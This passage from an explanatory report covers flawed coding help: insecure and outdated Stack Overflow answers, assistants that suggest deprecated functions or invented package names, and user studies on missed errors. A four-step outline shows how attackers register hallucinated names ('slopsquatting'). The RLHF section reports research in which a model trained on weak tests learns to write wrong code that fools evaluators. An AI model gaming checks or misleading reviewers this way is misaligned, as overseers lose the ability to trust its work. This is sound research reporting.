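For Python, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% in the 2018 data to 4.9% in the 2022 data. This comparison is fairly reliable because Jallow and Bugiel ran the original program and reproduced the original numbers on the old data. For C and C++, the number of snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254. But they had to change the method and used a newer version of the scanning software, so changes in the code on Stack Overflow may account for only part of the increase.

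Detection tools can also do worse on new data. DICOS looks for signs of insecure code in a post's edit history. Its developers reported that 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure, but Jallow and Bugiel found that only 11% were when they ran it on data from two years later. They also could not reproduce the tool's original counts on the old data, so the drop may partly reflect problems with the software. At the 11% rate, a warning system built on DICOS would give about eight false alarms for each correct warning.

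The findings about surface cues held up better when the studies were repeated. The original Python study and its repeat both found that users with high and low reputations were equally likely to post insecure code. In both the original DICOS study and its repeat, accepted and other answers had similar shares of insecure code, though the repeat's result is weak evidence if most of the tool's warnings were wrong.

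The Android results from 2017 also proved stable. Jallow and Bugiel couldn't rerun the classifier because Fischer and colleagues had not released it, so they checked what had happened to the labeled snippets. They found 2,370 of the snippets on Stack Overflow, including 687 labeled insecure. By September 2023, more than seven years after the original data was collected, users had fixed nine of those 687.

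## Outdated answers and assistants that recommend retired functions

Unlike the trust-everything code for Android, an outdated answer was once correct. The developers of a library, ready-made code for other programs to use, may later rename a function, change what it accepts or remove it. Usually they first deprecate it, meaning they keep it for now but advise against using it and plan to remove it. A program that calls a deprecated function often still runs, perhaps with a warning, and breaks only when someone installs a later version of the library.

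### Finding obsolete answers through comments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for answers of this kind by searching readers' comments for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". (This is a different team from the one that checked Java library calls.) They dropped answers where the same word appeared in the question or any of its answers, since those threads were probably about an obsolete technology. This left 52,177 answers in a copy of the site from August 2017.

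The researchers checked a random sample of 669 of these answers and found that the method had wrongly identified 167 (25%) as obsolete. Some commenters had used the word in another sense, and others were only asking whether the answer was still current. The researchers then kept sampling until they had 669 obsolete answers to analyze more closely. Changes in libraries accounted for 31.7% of these and changes in programming languages for 30.9%. Most of the rest involved dead links or old versions of tools.

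Web and mobile technologies had the highest shares of answers that commenters flagged as outdated: 0.36% for Node.js (a system for running JavaScript on servers), 0.34% for Ajax, and 0.32% for both Android and Objective-C. These shares are low partly because they count only answers that drew a comment with one of four words. In a check that didn't depend on comments, half of the 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard, cited one that a newer RFC had replaced. Users had updated only 5.7% of those answers.

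### Why an answer's date is a weak signal

Of the flagged answers, 58.4% were flagged within 24 hours of being posted. In one case, a commenter pointed out an obsolete function within two minutes, and the answerer corrected it. Software rarely changes that fast, so most of these answers were probably obsolete when posted. The answerers may have learned the method years earlier and never heard that it had changed.

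The true share among all obsolete answers is probably lower than 58.4%. New answers get a lot of attention in their first day, while an answer that becomes obsolete in its fifth year may never get a comment. The figure also comes from the full set of answers, a quarter of which were not really obsolete.

An answer's date is weak evidence of whether it still works. Someone can post a five-year-old method today, and an old answer may still work because the function never changed or the reader is using old software. The researchers judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers in their sample could still help people using earlier versions. Looking at the date, as freeCodeCamp advises, is therefore useful mainly as a reminder to check further. A version number is more helpful because the reader can compare it with the version they have installed.

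### Why the warnings stayed in the comments

After a comment flagged an answer as obsolete, users updated the answer in only 20.5% of cases and added a new one in 6.3%. When they did respond, they took 118 days on average. About 44% of the flagged answers were accepted, and Zhang and colleagues found no asker who had moved the acceptance mark to a different answer afterwards.

Someone other than the answerer usually notices that an answer is obsolete. Answerers flagged 24.3% of the obsolete answers themselves, while 38.2% of the flags came from people who had not previously taken part in the thread. An answerer may have left the site or stopped working in that field.

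Stack Overflow's rules also make it easier to comment on an answer than to correct it. A user needs 50 reputation points to comment anywhere but 2,000 to edit someone else's answer directly. Users with fewer than 2,000 have to suggest an edit and wait for reviewers. A companion study by the same researchers describes one case in which reviewers rejected a correction and told the user to post it as a comment or an answer, even though the site's guidelines discourage corrections in comments.

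The companion study, *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), labeled 3,000 randomly chosen comments on answers. It judged 75.6% informative, and 17.3% pointed out a weakness such as a coding error or a limitation. Of the comments posted on the first day, 70.8% were informative, compared with 81.0% of those posted after more than a year. On accepted answers, 77.1% of the comments were posted after the asker accepted the answer. But at most 14.1% of the answers with comments were edited after receiving one, so a reader who skips the comments will often miss a correction.

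Comments warning that an answer was obsolete were often good enough to act on. In the study of obsolete answers, 78.6% of these warnings included some evidence, and in 44.8% of cases a comment gave an updated solution.

Readers may still miss these comments. Stack Overflow showed at most five comments under an answer until the reader clicked for more. It ranked them by votes, with ties going to the oldest. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 87% of comments had no votes, so in practice the site mostly showed the earliest ones. The hidden comments were just as informative as the visible ones. Only 5.8% of answers had hidden comments, but those answers received about 30% of all views.

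This problem did not affect most warnings about obsolete answers, since 73.5% were the top-ranked comment. One likely reason is that so many of them were posted on the first day. A warning posted years later, after software changes have made a correct answer obsolete, is less likely to be among the first five comments.

### Changes to the order of answers

In 2021, Stack Overflow stopped placing the accepted answer first, a practice that had favored many obsolete answers. But sorting by total score can still keep an old answer at the top, because it has had years to collect votes. In 2022, the site added a "Trending" sort order that gives recent votes more weight, but kept highest total score as the default.

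The two changes can help only if the page has a better answer to move up, and Trending also needs people to vote for that answer. Users seldom added a new answer after a warning, so on many pages the only up-to-date information may be in a comment, which neither change moves. The comment studies used data from 2017, before both changes, so they cannot show whether readers now copy fewer outdated answers.

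### How an assistant comes to suggest a retired function

Code assistants inherit some of this material. Most of the models behind them learned from public sources such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, which contain faulty code, as Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*. Code that was correct when someone wrote it can cause trouble too. PyTorch, a library for machine learning, has changed the name of one mathematical function twice. It was `torch.gels` until 2019, then `torch.lstsq` until 2021, and is now `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model can come to suggest the second name as follows:

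1. Until 2021, programmers who needed the function wrote `torch.lstsq`, and many of their programs are still online.
2. PyTorch's developers deprecated that name. At that moment, nearly all the existing examples used it, and examples of the new name built up slowly.
3. A company trained a model on a large collection of public code. From this, the model learned which text tends to follow which, so a name that often appeared in a certain setting became a likely choice in that setting.
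4. A programmer asks for code in a similar setting. The model produces the likely name, and unless it looks something up, no step compares that name with PyTorch's current list of functions.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often earlier models used deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. Then they took real code that called one or the other, cut it off just before the call, and had seven models, the most capable of which was GPT-3.5, write the next line. Most completions used neither function. Among those that used one of the two, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one, depending on the model.

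The surrounding code made a large difference. When it came from a program that had used the deprecated function, the models chose that function 70% to 90% of the time. When it came from a program that had used the replacement, they chose the deprecated function only 9% to 18% of the time. Overall, the researchers found about twice as many public examples of the replacements as of the deprecated functions, so a model can repeat old code that is in the minority if that code is common in the kind of program the model is completing.

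An assistant working in an old project is more likely to keep using deprecated functions. That is not always a mistake, since the project may run on an old version of the library that lacks the replacements. The models also did worse where the change was small. They used deprecated functions in roughly 50% to 70% of the relevant completions for PyTorch, which had moved many functions to a new location without changing how they worked, compared with around 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn.

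### Writing code for a particular version

Programmers need code that works with the library version they have, which may not be the newest. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write such code with *GitChameleon 2.0*, a set of 328 Python problems. Each problem names a library version released between 2014 and 2023 and comes with tests that run the code under that version. The researchers chose versions that were probably in most of the models' training data, so the difficulty was not confusing one version with another.

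One problem requires a type of chart made with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the `bw` option, which that version had deprecated in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The code looks fine to anyone who learned the earlier version.

The leading models solved about half of the problems without help. The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, software searched a collection of documentation and included the three closest matches in the request. In the other, the model received the error message from a simple test and could try again.

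| Model | Unaided | With retrieved documentation | With an error message and a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

The best result with documentation was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. All these models are from 2025, and later ones may well score much higher. Documentation helped every model in the table, and running the code helped more. That pattern is more likely to last than the scores are.

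These errors still occurred with a newer model in 2026. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes VersionExec, a test built by running GPT-5.4's code under an older and a newer version of each library. The researchers kept only the tasks where the code failed under at least one version, so the test does not show how often such errors occur.

Running the code does not catch every outdated answer, because a deprecated function, one due to be removed, can still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) used tasks that a program could complete with either a current function or a deprecated one. On tasks that involved updating existing code, one of the paper's methods succeeded 80.49% of the time when deprecated functions were accepted and 50.00% when they were not, so nearly four in ten of its working solutions relied on a deprecated function. Many libraries print a warning when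 a program calls such a function, and a team can set its test suite to treat those warnings as failures.

### When documentation and pinned versions fail

Retrieved documentation helps only if the search finds the right page. In the GitChameleon tests, the search found about half of the relevant documents, which probably explains some of the remaining failures.

A model can also be given the correct documentation and still write code that fails. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, too late for most of the models to have learned about them. With only a short notice of the change, the models tried to follow it in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. With the full documentation added, 66.36% ran. Telling the models to reason about the change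 or to check their code against the documentation raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points.

The researchers present this as a conflict between what a model learned in training and the information in the request. Their breakdown suggests that outdated training was only part of the problem. When a model failed to adopt a change, it called the old function in 16.4% of cases, but it left out the function altogether in 42.1%. Wrong parameters were a common reason that code didn't run. The models were small or dated by 2026, with GPT-4o-mini among the best known, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

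Many projects pin their versions by keeping a file that lists the exact version of each library to install. This keeps working code from breaking when a library changes. It also lets an assistant find out which version to write for, and lets the team test new code under the conditions in which it will run. The testing may matter most, because models without help failed about half of the GitChameleon problems even though each problem included the version.

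Pinning has limits. A chatbot without access to the project can't read the file. An agent that tests its code on a different machine, with newer libraries, can get a passing result that doesn't show the code works with the pinned versions. A version pinned for years may contain security holes that later releases fixed. Documentation can also go out of date, especially inside a company, and an outdated internal document contributed to one of the incidents covered later.

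### Package names that do not exist

Sometimes an assistant recommends a software package that never existed. Programmers install most libraries as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, by typing a short command with the package's name. A model can produce a name that fits the usual naming pattern but belongs to no package.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they gave and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same programming questions on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial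 models had disappeared, at least among the leading ones. None of the five did better than the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%.

An invented name appeared in 2% to 3% of all answers. The models answered without looking anything up, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A coding agent that searches the registry before it answers should do better.

Normally this error is easy to catch. The install command fails because the registry has no such package, and the programmer looks for another. But anyone can register an unused name, and that makes an attack possible:

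1. An attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the names it invents.
2. The attacker registers one of them and uploads a harmful package.
3. A programmer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs it.
4. The install command succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A programmer who looks up the recommended package now finds that it exists, so the lookup no longer exposes the mistake.

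To see how often people register package names that models have invented, Churilov checked 2,282 such names against the live registries in November 2026, about six months after the models produced them. Twenty-five (1.1%) had been registered, and at least one of these contained malware. Twenty-two looked like ordinary packages, but Churilov did not inspect their contents. Some may be harmless, since researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. Separately, the models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware the registries found and removed.

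A lookup would still have caught nearly all the invented names, but the few it would have missed are the dangerous ones, and an attacker can choose to register names that many people will see. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' assistants. More than half of the 104 differ by only one character from the name of a real package, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

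Lookups can also raise false alarms. In Python, the name in the code often differs from the name in the registry. For example, `import yaml` loads the PyYAML package. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such correct code as an error. Removing those cases, along with names the registries would not accept and packages that already existed, lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth. A programmer can avoid both mistakes by starting from the library's official documentation, which gives the exact name to install, rather than only checking whether the suggested name exists.

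## Fluent wrong answers from chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose, on November 30, 2022. Within days, people were posting large numbers of its answers on Stack Overflow, and the site's moderators banned the practice. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' explanation that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good". The moderators also said that the answers were very easy to produce and that many people posting them lacked the expertise or willingness to check them first.

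The ease of producing chatbot answers mattered as much as their errors. Before ChatGPT, a long, well-organized answer usually took a while to write, so readers could treat it as weak evidence that the author knew the subject. With ChatGPT, anyone could post one within seconds. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content* reported that users had posted thousands of ChatGPT answers, and that someone knowledgeable would have to read each one in detail.

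The moderators therefore judged answers by their source. They threatened sanctions against anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the post would otherwise have been acceptable. This kind of rule saves the work of checking each answer, but it also rejects every correct answer that ChatGPT writes.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, found that answers on the site received more upvotes afterwards, while users posted fewer questions and answers. Since votes are a poor guide to correctness, the extra upvotes show only that readers liked the answers better. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, the ban was still in force when Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow's parent network, later experimented with AI answers. By then the site's help page also gave a simpler reason for the ban, that anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere.

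### How often ChatGPT was wrong in 2023

The moderators gave no figure for how often ChatGPT was wrong, but Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, using 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of the site. They chose similar numbers of popular, average and little-viewed questions, and of questions from before and after ChatGPT's release. They pasted each question into a new chat with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model, and kept the first answer.

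Two of the researchers labeled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted Stack Overflow answer, official documentation and other online sources. In an early trial, their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After they refined their definitions, it reached 0.83. The labeling took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer, which gives some idea of the workload the moderators would have faced.

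The researchers counted an answer as correct only if they found no error in any sentence, and 52% of the answers failed this test. An answer with working code and one misused term would fail, so the share of useless answers was lower. If the moderators had received a similar mix and enforced their ban perfectly, they would have rejected about 48 error-free answers for every 52 with an error.

Many incorrect answers had more than one kind of error:

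| Kind of error | Share of incorrect answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Asked how to use a feature of C++, ChatGPT explained the benefits of a related idea |
| Factual | 36% | ChatGPT claimed that a function solved a problem when it did not |
| Code | 28% | The code did not work or gave the wrong output |
| Terminology | 12% | ChatGPT labeled Python code as Perl |

Conceptual errors resemble what the opening section called an answer that is correct for a different question. In one case, the asker's web page did not show the file upload box. ChatGPT explained how to set the file's path and find the file on the computer, while the accepted answer fixed the box.

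Among the code errors, 48% involved wrong logic and 39% wrong use of library functions. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a compiler reports immediately. One logic error was a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10. No number meets both conditions, so the program skips the loop without reporting an error.

ChatGPT was wrong less often on popular and older questions. It got 45% of the most-viewed questions wrong, compared with 58% of the least-viewed, and 47% of the older questions wrong, compared with 58% of those posted after its release. This is probably because its training data contained more about popular and older topics. A user could therefore have trusted it somewhat more on those topics, but nearly half of its answers on them still contained an error.

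### Confident wording

Of ChatGPT's 517 answers, 77% contained repetitive, irrelevant or unnecessary material. The 517 answers were also about a quarter longer than the human answers on average. To study the style more closely, Kabir and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 2,000 more questions and used a word-counting program to compare them with human answers.

Words linked to analytical thinking were 21% more common in ChatGPT's answers than in people's, and words linked to confidence and influence were 13% more common. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 10% less common, and fillers such as "you know" were 83% less common. But ChatGPT did not use significantly more words that express certainty, such as "always". Its answers seem to have sounded confident partly because they had fewer hedges and fillers.

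ChatGPT also used fewer words about risk than people did, which the researchers took to mean that people warn about a solution's side effects more often. A word count can't show whether a particular warning was needed, but a missing warning can do harm. Someone who isn't told that a command deletes files may run it without making a backup first.

The analysis did not compare ChatGPT's correct answers with its incorrect ones, so it does not show whether style helps readers tell them apart. But careful prose may influence readers if they have learned from human writers to associate it with knowledge.

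### Recognizing the machine and finding the error

Kabir and colleagues then tested how well programmers judged such answers. They recruited 12 people: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Most had three to eight years of programming experience and rated themselves proficient.

The researchers picked eight of the 517 questions, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer in random order and in the same format. They rated both for correctness and other qualities, said which they preferred, and guessed which one ChatGPT had written. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and completed about five questions, which produced 56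 pairs of ratings.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Recognized which answer came from ChatGPT | 80.75% |
| Failed to identify an incorrect answer | 39.34% |
| Preferred ChatGPT's answer | 34.82% |
| Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, share that were incorrect | 77.27% |

On average, participants rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 to 3.21 out of 5), more concise and more useful, so they did notice a difference in quality. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, they showed no sign of picking out its correct ones. Five of its eight answers were incorrect, so if preference were unrelated to correctness, about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been incorrect. The actual figure was 77%, which is not clearly different given only about 20 such choices.

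Participants were much better at recognizing ChatGPT's answers than at finding the mistakes in them, which takes different skills. To recognize the answers, ten of the 12 participants relied on language, such as how formal it was, and seven on length, but correct and incorrect answers share these features. Five participants mentioned strange errors that a person would be unlikely to make, but such errors are easy to catch.

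A participant who rejected every answer they thought came from ChatGPT would have missed only 19% of its incorrect answers but also rejected 81% of its correct ones, assuming they recognized both kinds equally well. A provenance label, which states who or what wrote the code, would make recognition perfect, but the reader would still have to find the error.

Ten of the 12 participants read through the answers looking for flaws in the logic, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms and read documentation. Four compared the two answers, which someone using only a chatbot can't do unless they find a second answer. All 12 ran at least some of the code on their own computers, and nine also used an online tool for running code. They still often missed errors when an answer was hard to verify, for example because checking it meant reading long documentation.

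When asked why they had missed an error, seven participants said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. But there was no statistically significant link between overlooking errors and how familiar participants said they were with the topic.

Expertise may still help. A study of twelve people can detect only a large effect, familiarity was self-reported, and participants could skip questions on topics they did not know. The 39% figure is also rough. Even if all 56 ratings had been of incorrect answers, the usual margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction, and the ratings covered only five wrong answers. The study also does not report how often participants judged correct answers to be wrong, so we can't tell whether those who caught more errors were better judges or just more suspicious.

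Other research also suggests that explanations can persuade people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small interview study that was not about programming, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's incorrect answer in 9 of 13 cases. They said they paid attention to its explanations, sources and any inconsistencies. Noticing an inconsistency was often useful because it tended to prompt follow-up questions.

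*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that some programmers verify code only by asking the model to explain it. The explanation can be wrong too, even when the model has just written the code. If the model has misinterpreted the task, it may accurately describe code that does the wrong thing. An explanation works as a check only if the programmer compares it with what the code does.

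### How training can make errors harder to spot

Companies don't train chatbots only on existing text. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually works as follows:

1. People rate the model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments.
3. The chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

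If the raters overlook an error, the wrong answer scores as well as a correct one. Training can therefore make the model better at producing answers that look right without making its answers correct more often. This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive.

Votes can have the same effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers trained one model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, then rewarded a second model for answers that the first scored highly. The second model learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

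Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also misleads people trying to find errors. For the programming part, they used difficult exercises with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. They compared DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model that writes code, before and after training it with a reward.

The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people judged programs in a pilot study. Because these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the exercise. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

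To judge the results, the researchers hired 20 students with Python experience and kept the 10 who did careful work in a training round. They had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether the model wrote a program before or after its training, and they never saw the same exercise twice.

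| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time spent per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share that were correct barely changed. The miss rate in the second row covers only exercises that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a different mix of exercises. The evaluators did not try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

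The evaluators' notes and the code suggest three reasons why the trained model's wrong programs were more convincing:

- They passed the evaluators' own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, a wrong program could pass all three to five.
- They were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named steps, and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on tests instead.
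- They had fewer obvious faults. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on an edge case, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it.

In one exercise, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the one written afterwards passed only 26.8%. But the earlier program was clearly organized, so evaluators could quickly find the faulty step. The later program, which put everything into nested loops and conditions, passed every test the evaluators tried, so they accepted it.

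The researchers also tried rewarding the model only when its program passed all the tests for an exercise. The model then wrote more correct programs, and the evaluators' miss rate rose much less. This suggests that rewarding the model on weak checks caused the problem, and that stronger checks can reduce it. Models trained to criticize code might also help reviewers, as a later section discusses.

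### Objections to the training experiment

The evaluators had only 10 minutes, and they would surely have caught more errors with an hour and a full set of tests. The time limit can't explain the whole increase, because it was the same before and after training. It may have made the increase larger, since complicated code takes longer to understand. How much this matters in practice depends on how long programmers spend checking an assistant's code, and many may spend less than 10 minutes.

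Another objection is that the model was small. With seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, it may not have been able to solve many more of the exercises. A stronger model might earn the same reward by writing correct programs, in which case training would help. It might also write wrong programs whose errors are even harder to find. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

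The evidence is also statistically weak. Nine of the 10 evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training, but the result barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049). The exercises were short puzzles with exact specifications, unlike most software work.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code behind the experiment, part of which used questions about long stories. Evaluators' miss rates in that part had risen by more than 20 percentage points. But the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its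 answers more convincing.

When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the missing text, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, but their result still makes the story part weak evidence about how RLHF works when the model has the information it needs.

The programming part holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the exercise descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics did not rerun this part, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong.

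In a reply published with the LessWrong version, Wen's team says that cutting text short is common in popular training software, and that smaller companies may face the same problem. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. The critics answer that the paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these choices. They still accept the general claim that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

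The choice of reward also limits what the programming result can show. The model was trained against two easy tests, and the evaluators judged it mostly with a few easy tests. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to pass shallow checks and that people who rely on similar checks will then miss more errors, but it is weaker evidence about training on human approval, because no human approved or rejected the model's output during training.

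### How error rates have changed

ChatGPT's 52% error rate from 2023 is weak evidence about the assistants of 2026. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4, the next model, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Because they retested only failures, this result does not show GPT-4's overall error rate.

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh published *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* in 2025, but they too tested GPT-3.5, and the 2023 model LLaMA-2, because they had begun their study in May 2023. They mainly measured how closely the models' answers resembled accepted ones. An answer can be correct without resembling the accepted one, so their results can't be compared with the 52% either.

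Tests on programming exercises show a large improvement, but the scores depend heavily on the exercises. In *CodeEval* (2026), error rates on 602 Python problems ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to 76.1% for Command-R-Plus. Syntax errors averaged 1.8%, while logic errors and crashes averaged 12.4%, so most errors still showed up only when the code ran, if at all. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), the best single model scored 97.4% on one set of short Python exercises but 35.8% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks are more practical and use many libraries.

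Programming exercises test code, but chatbots' answers also include explanations and advice. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines what a coding agent told its user in 678 responses during a real project. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, wrote a 21,000-line tool for recovering data formats from Apple's compiled software. Two AI models from competing companies checked about 3,900 of its statements against the code and the project's history.

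| What the agent's statement did | Accurate, according to Claude |
|---|---|
| Reported a single fact, such as a test result | 94.3% |
| Explained how existing code worked | 91.1% |
| Diagnosed the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposed or described a change to the code | 79.4% |

The other model's figures were within two percentage points of these. The 79.4% is low mainly because it counts proposals that the user turned down as inaccurate. Without them, the figure is 93.4%. A person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in each category.

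Although most statements were accurate, 22% to 23% of the responses contained at least one error, even without counting proposed changes. Longer responses look more thorough, but they are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 6% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a response with four statements has a 22% chance of containing at least one error.

The figure of about 23% is the most comparable one here to ChatGPT's 52%, since both count a response as wrong if any part of it is wrong. But the difference doesn't measure progress, because the agent could read the project's files and run its code, while ChatGPT had only the text of the question. On the other hand, Leith's project involved unusually obscure material. The share of responses with an error may be higher than 23%, because the checkers scored only 3,900 of the 6,818 statements in the most prominent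 parts of the responses.

### Whether people have become better at finding the errors

A better model makes fewer errors, but people may still miss a large share of those that remain. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes close to repeating the human part of the 2023 ChatGPT study with a much larger group. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result meets some condition. Each participant saw ten assertions, five correct and five incorrect, each with its function and a description of what the function should do.

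Participants were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, so they could not use it to tell when they were more likely to be wrong.

One of the functions returns the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. An incorrect assertion from the study would require [1, 1], because it keeps the duplicate from the first list. The assertion looks reasonable and works when the first list has no repeated items. To see the mistake, someone has to try a list with a repeated item or work through one mentally.

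Some examples came with a comment explaining the assertion in plain English. On average, these comments did not make participants more accurate. Poor comments, which left out a condition or added one that was not in the assertion, led to less accurate judgments than good ones. Poor comments also raised confidence, from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. This supports what ChatGPT's users said in 2023 about being convinced by its explanations, and it is stronger evidence than their reports because the researchers controlled which explanation each person saw.

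The study used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it does not show how programmers cope with the latest models. The researchers included only functions for which those models had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on such short functions, but its mistakes might be harder to spot. Judging a one-line assertion is also different from judging a full answer with code and advice.

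When a chatbot makes fewer errors, readers can accept fewer wrong answers even if they become worse at spotting them. If 52 of 100 answers are wrong and readers miss 39% of those, they accept about 20 wrong answers. If 23 are wrong and readers miss 51%, they accept about 12.

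## Programmers working with and without an assistant

In the experiments described so far, people judged finished code. Programmers usually encounter an assistant's errors while they are working, when they can rewrite a suggestion, mix it with their own code or ignore it. Researchers have therefore compared the finished work of programmers who were given an assistant with that of programmers who were not. Some researchers also asked the programmers how well they thought they had done.

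### Security tasks with an early assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally.

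| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message, so that others can verify who sent it | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

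In the file task, the assistant often wrote code that checked only whether the path began with "/safedir", the name of the permitted folder. The path "/safedir/../private.txt" also begins that way, but ".." means "go up one folder", so the function opens a file it should refuse. Testing the function with one permitted file and one ordinary forbidden file would not reveal the flaw. A secure function finds where the path actually leads before checking it. Participants who wrote one either knew the method or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less.

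In the signing task, the assistant often used libraries whose documentation included a warning that they were insecure. One participant received code that would not run, used the error message to identify a missing line, added it, and wrote tests to see whether the function signed messages correctly. The tests passed, but none of them concerned security, and the participant submitted an insecure answer.

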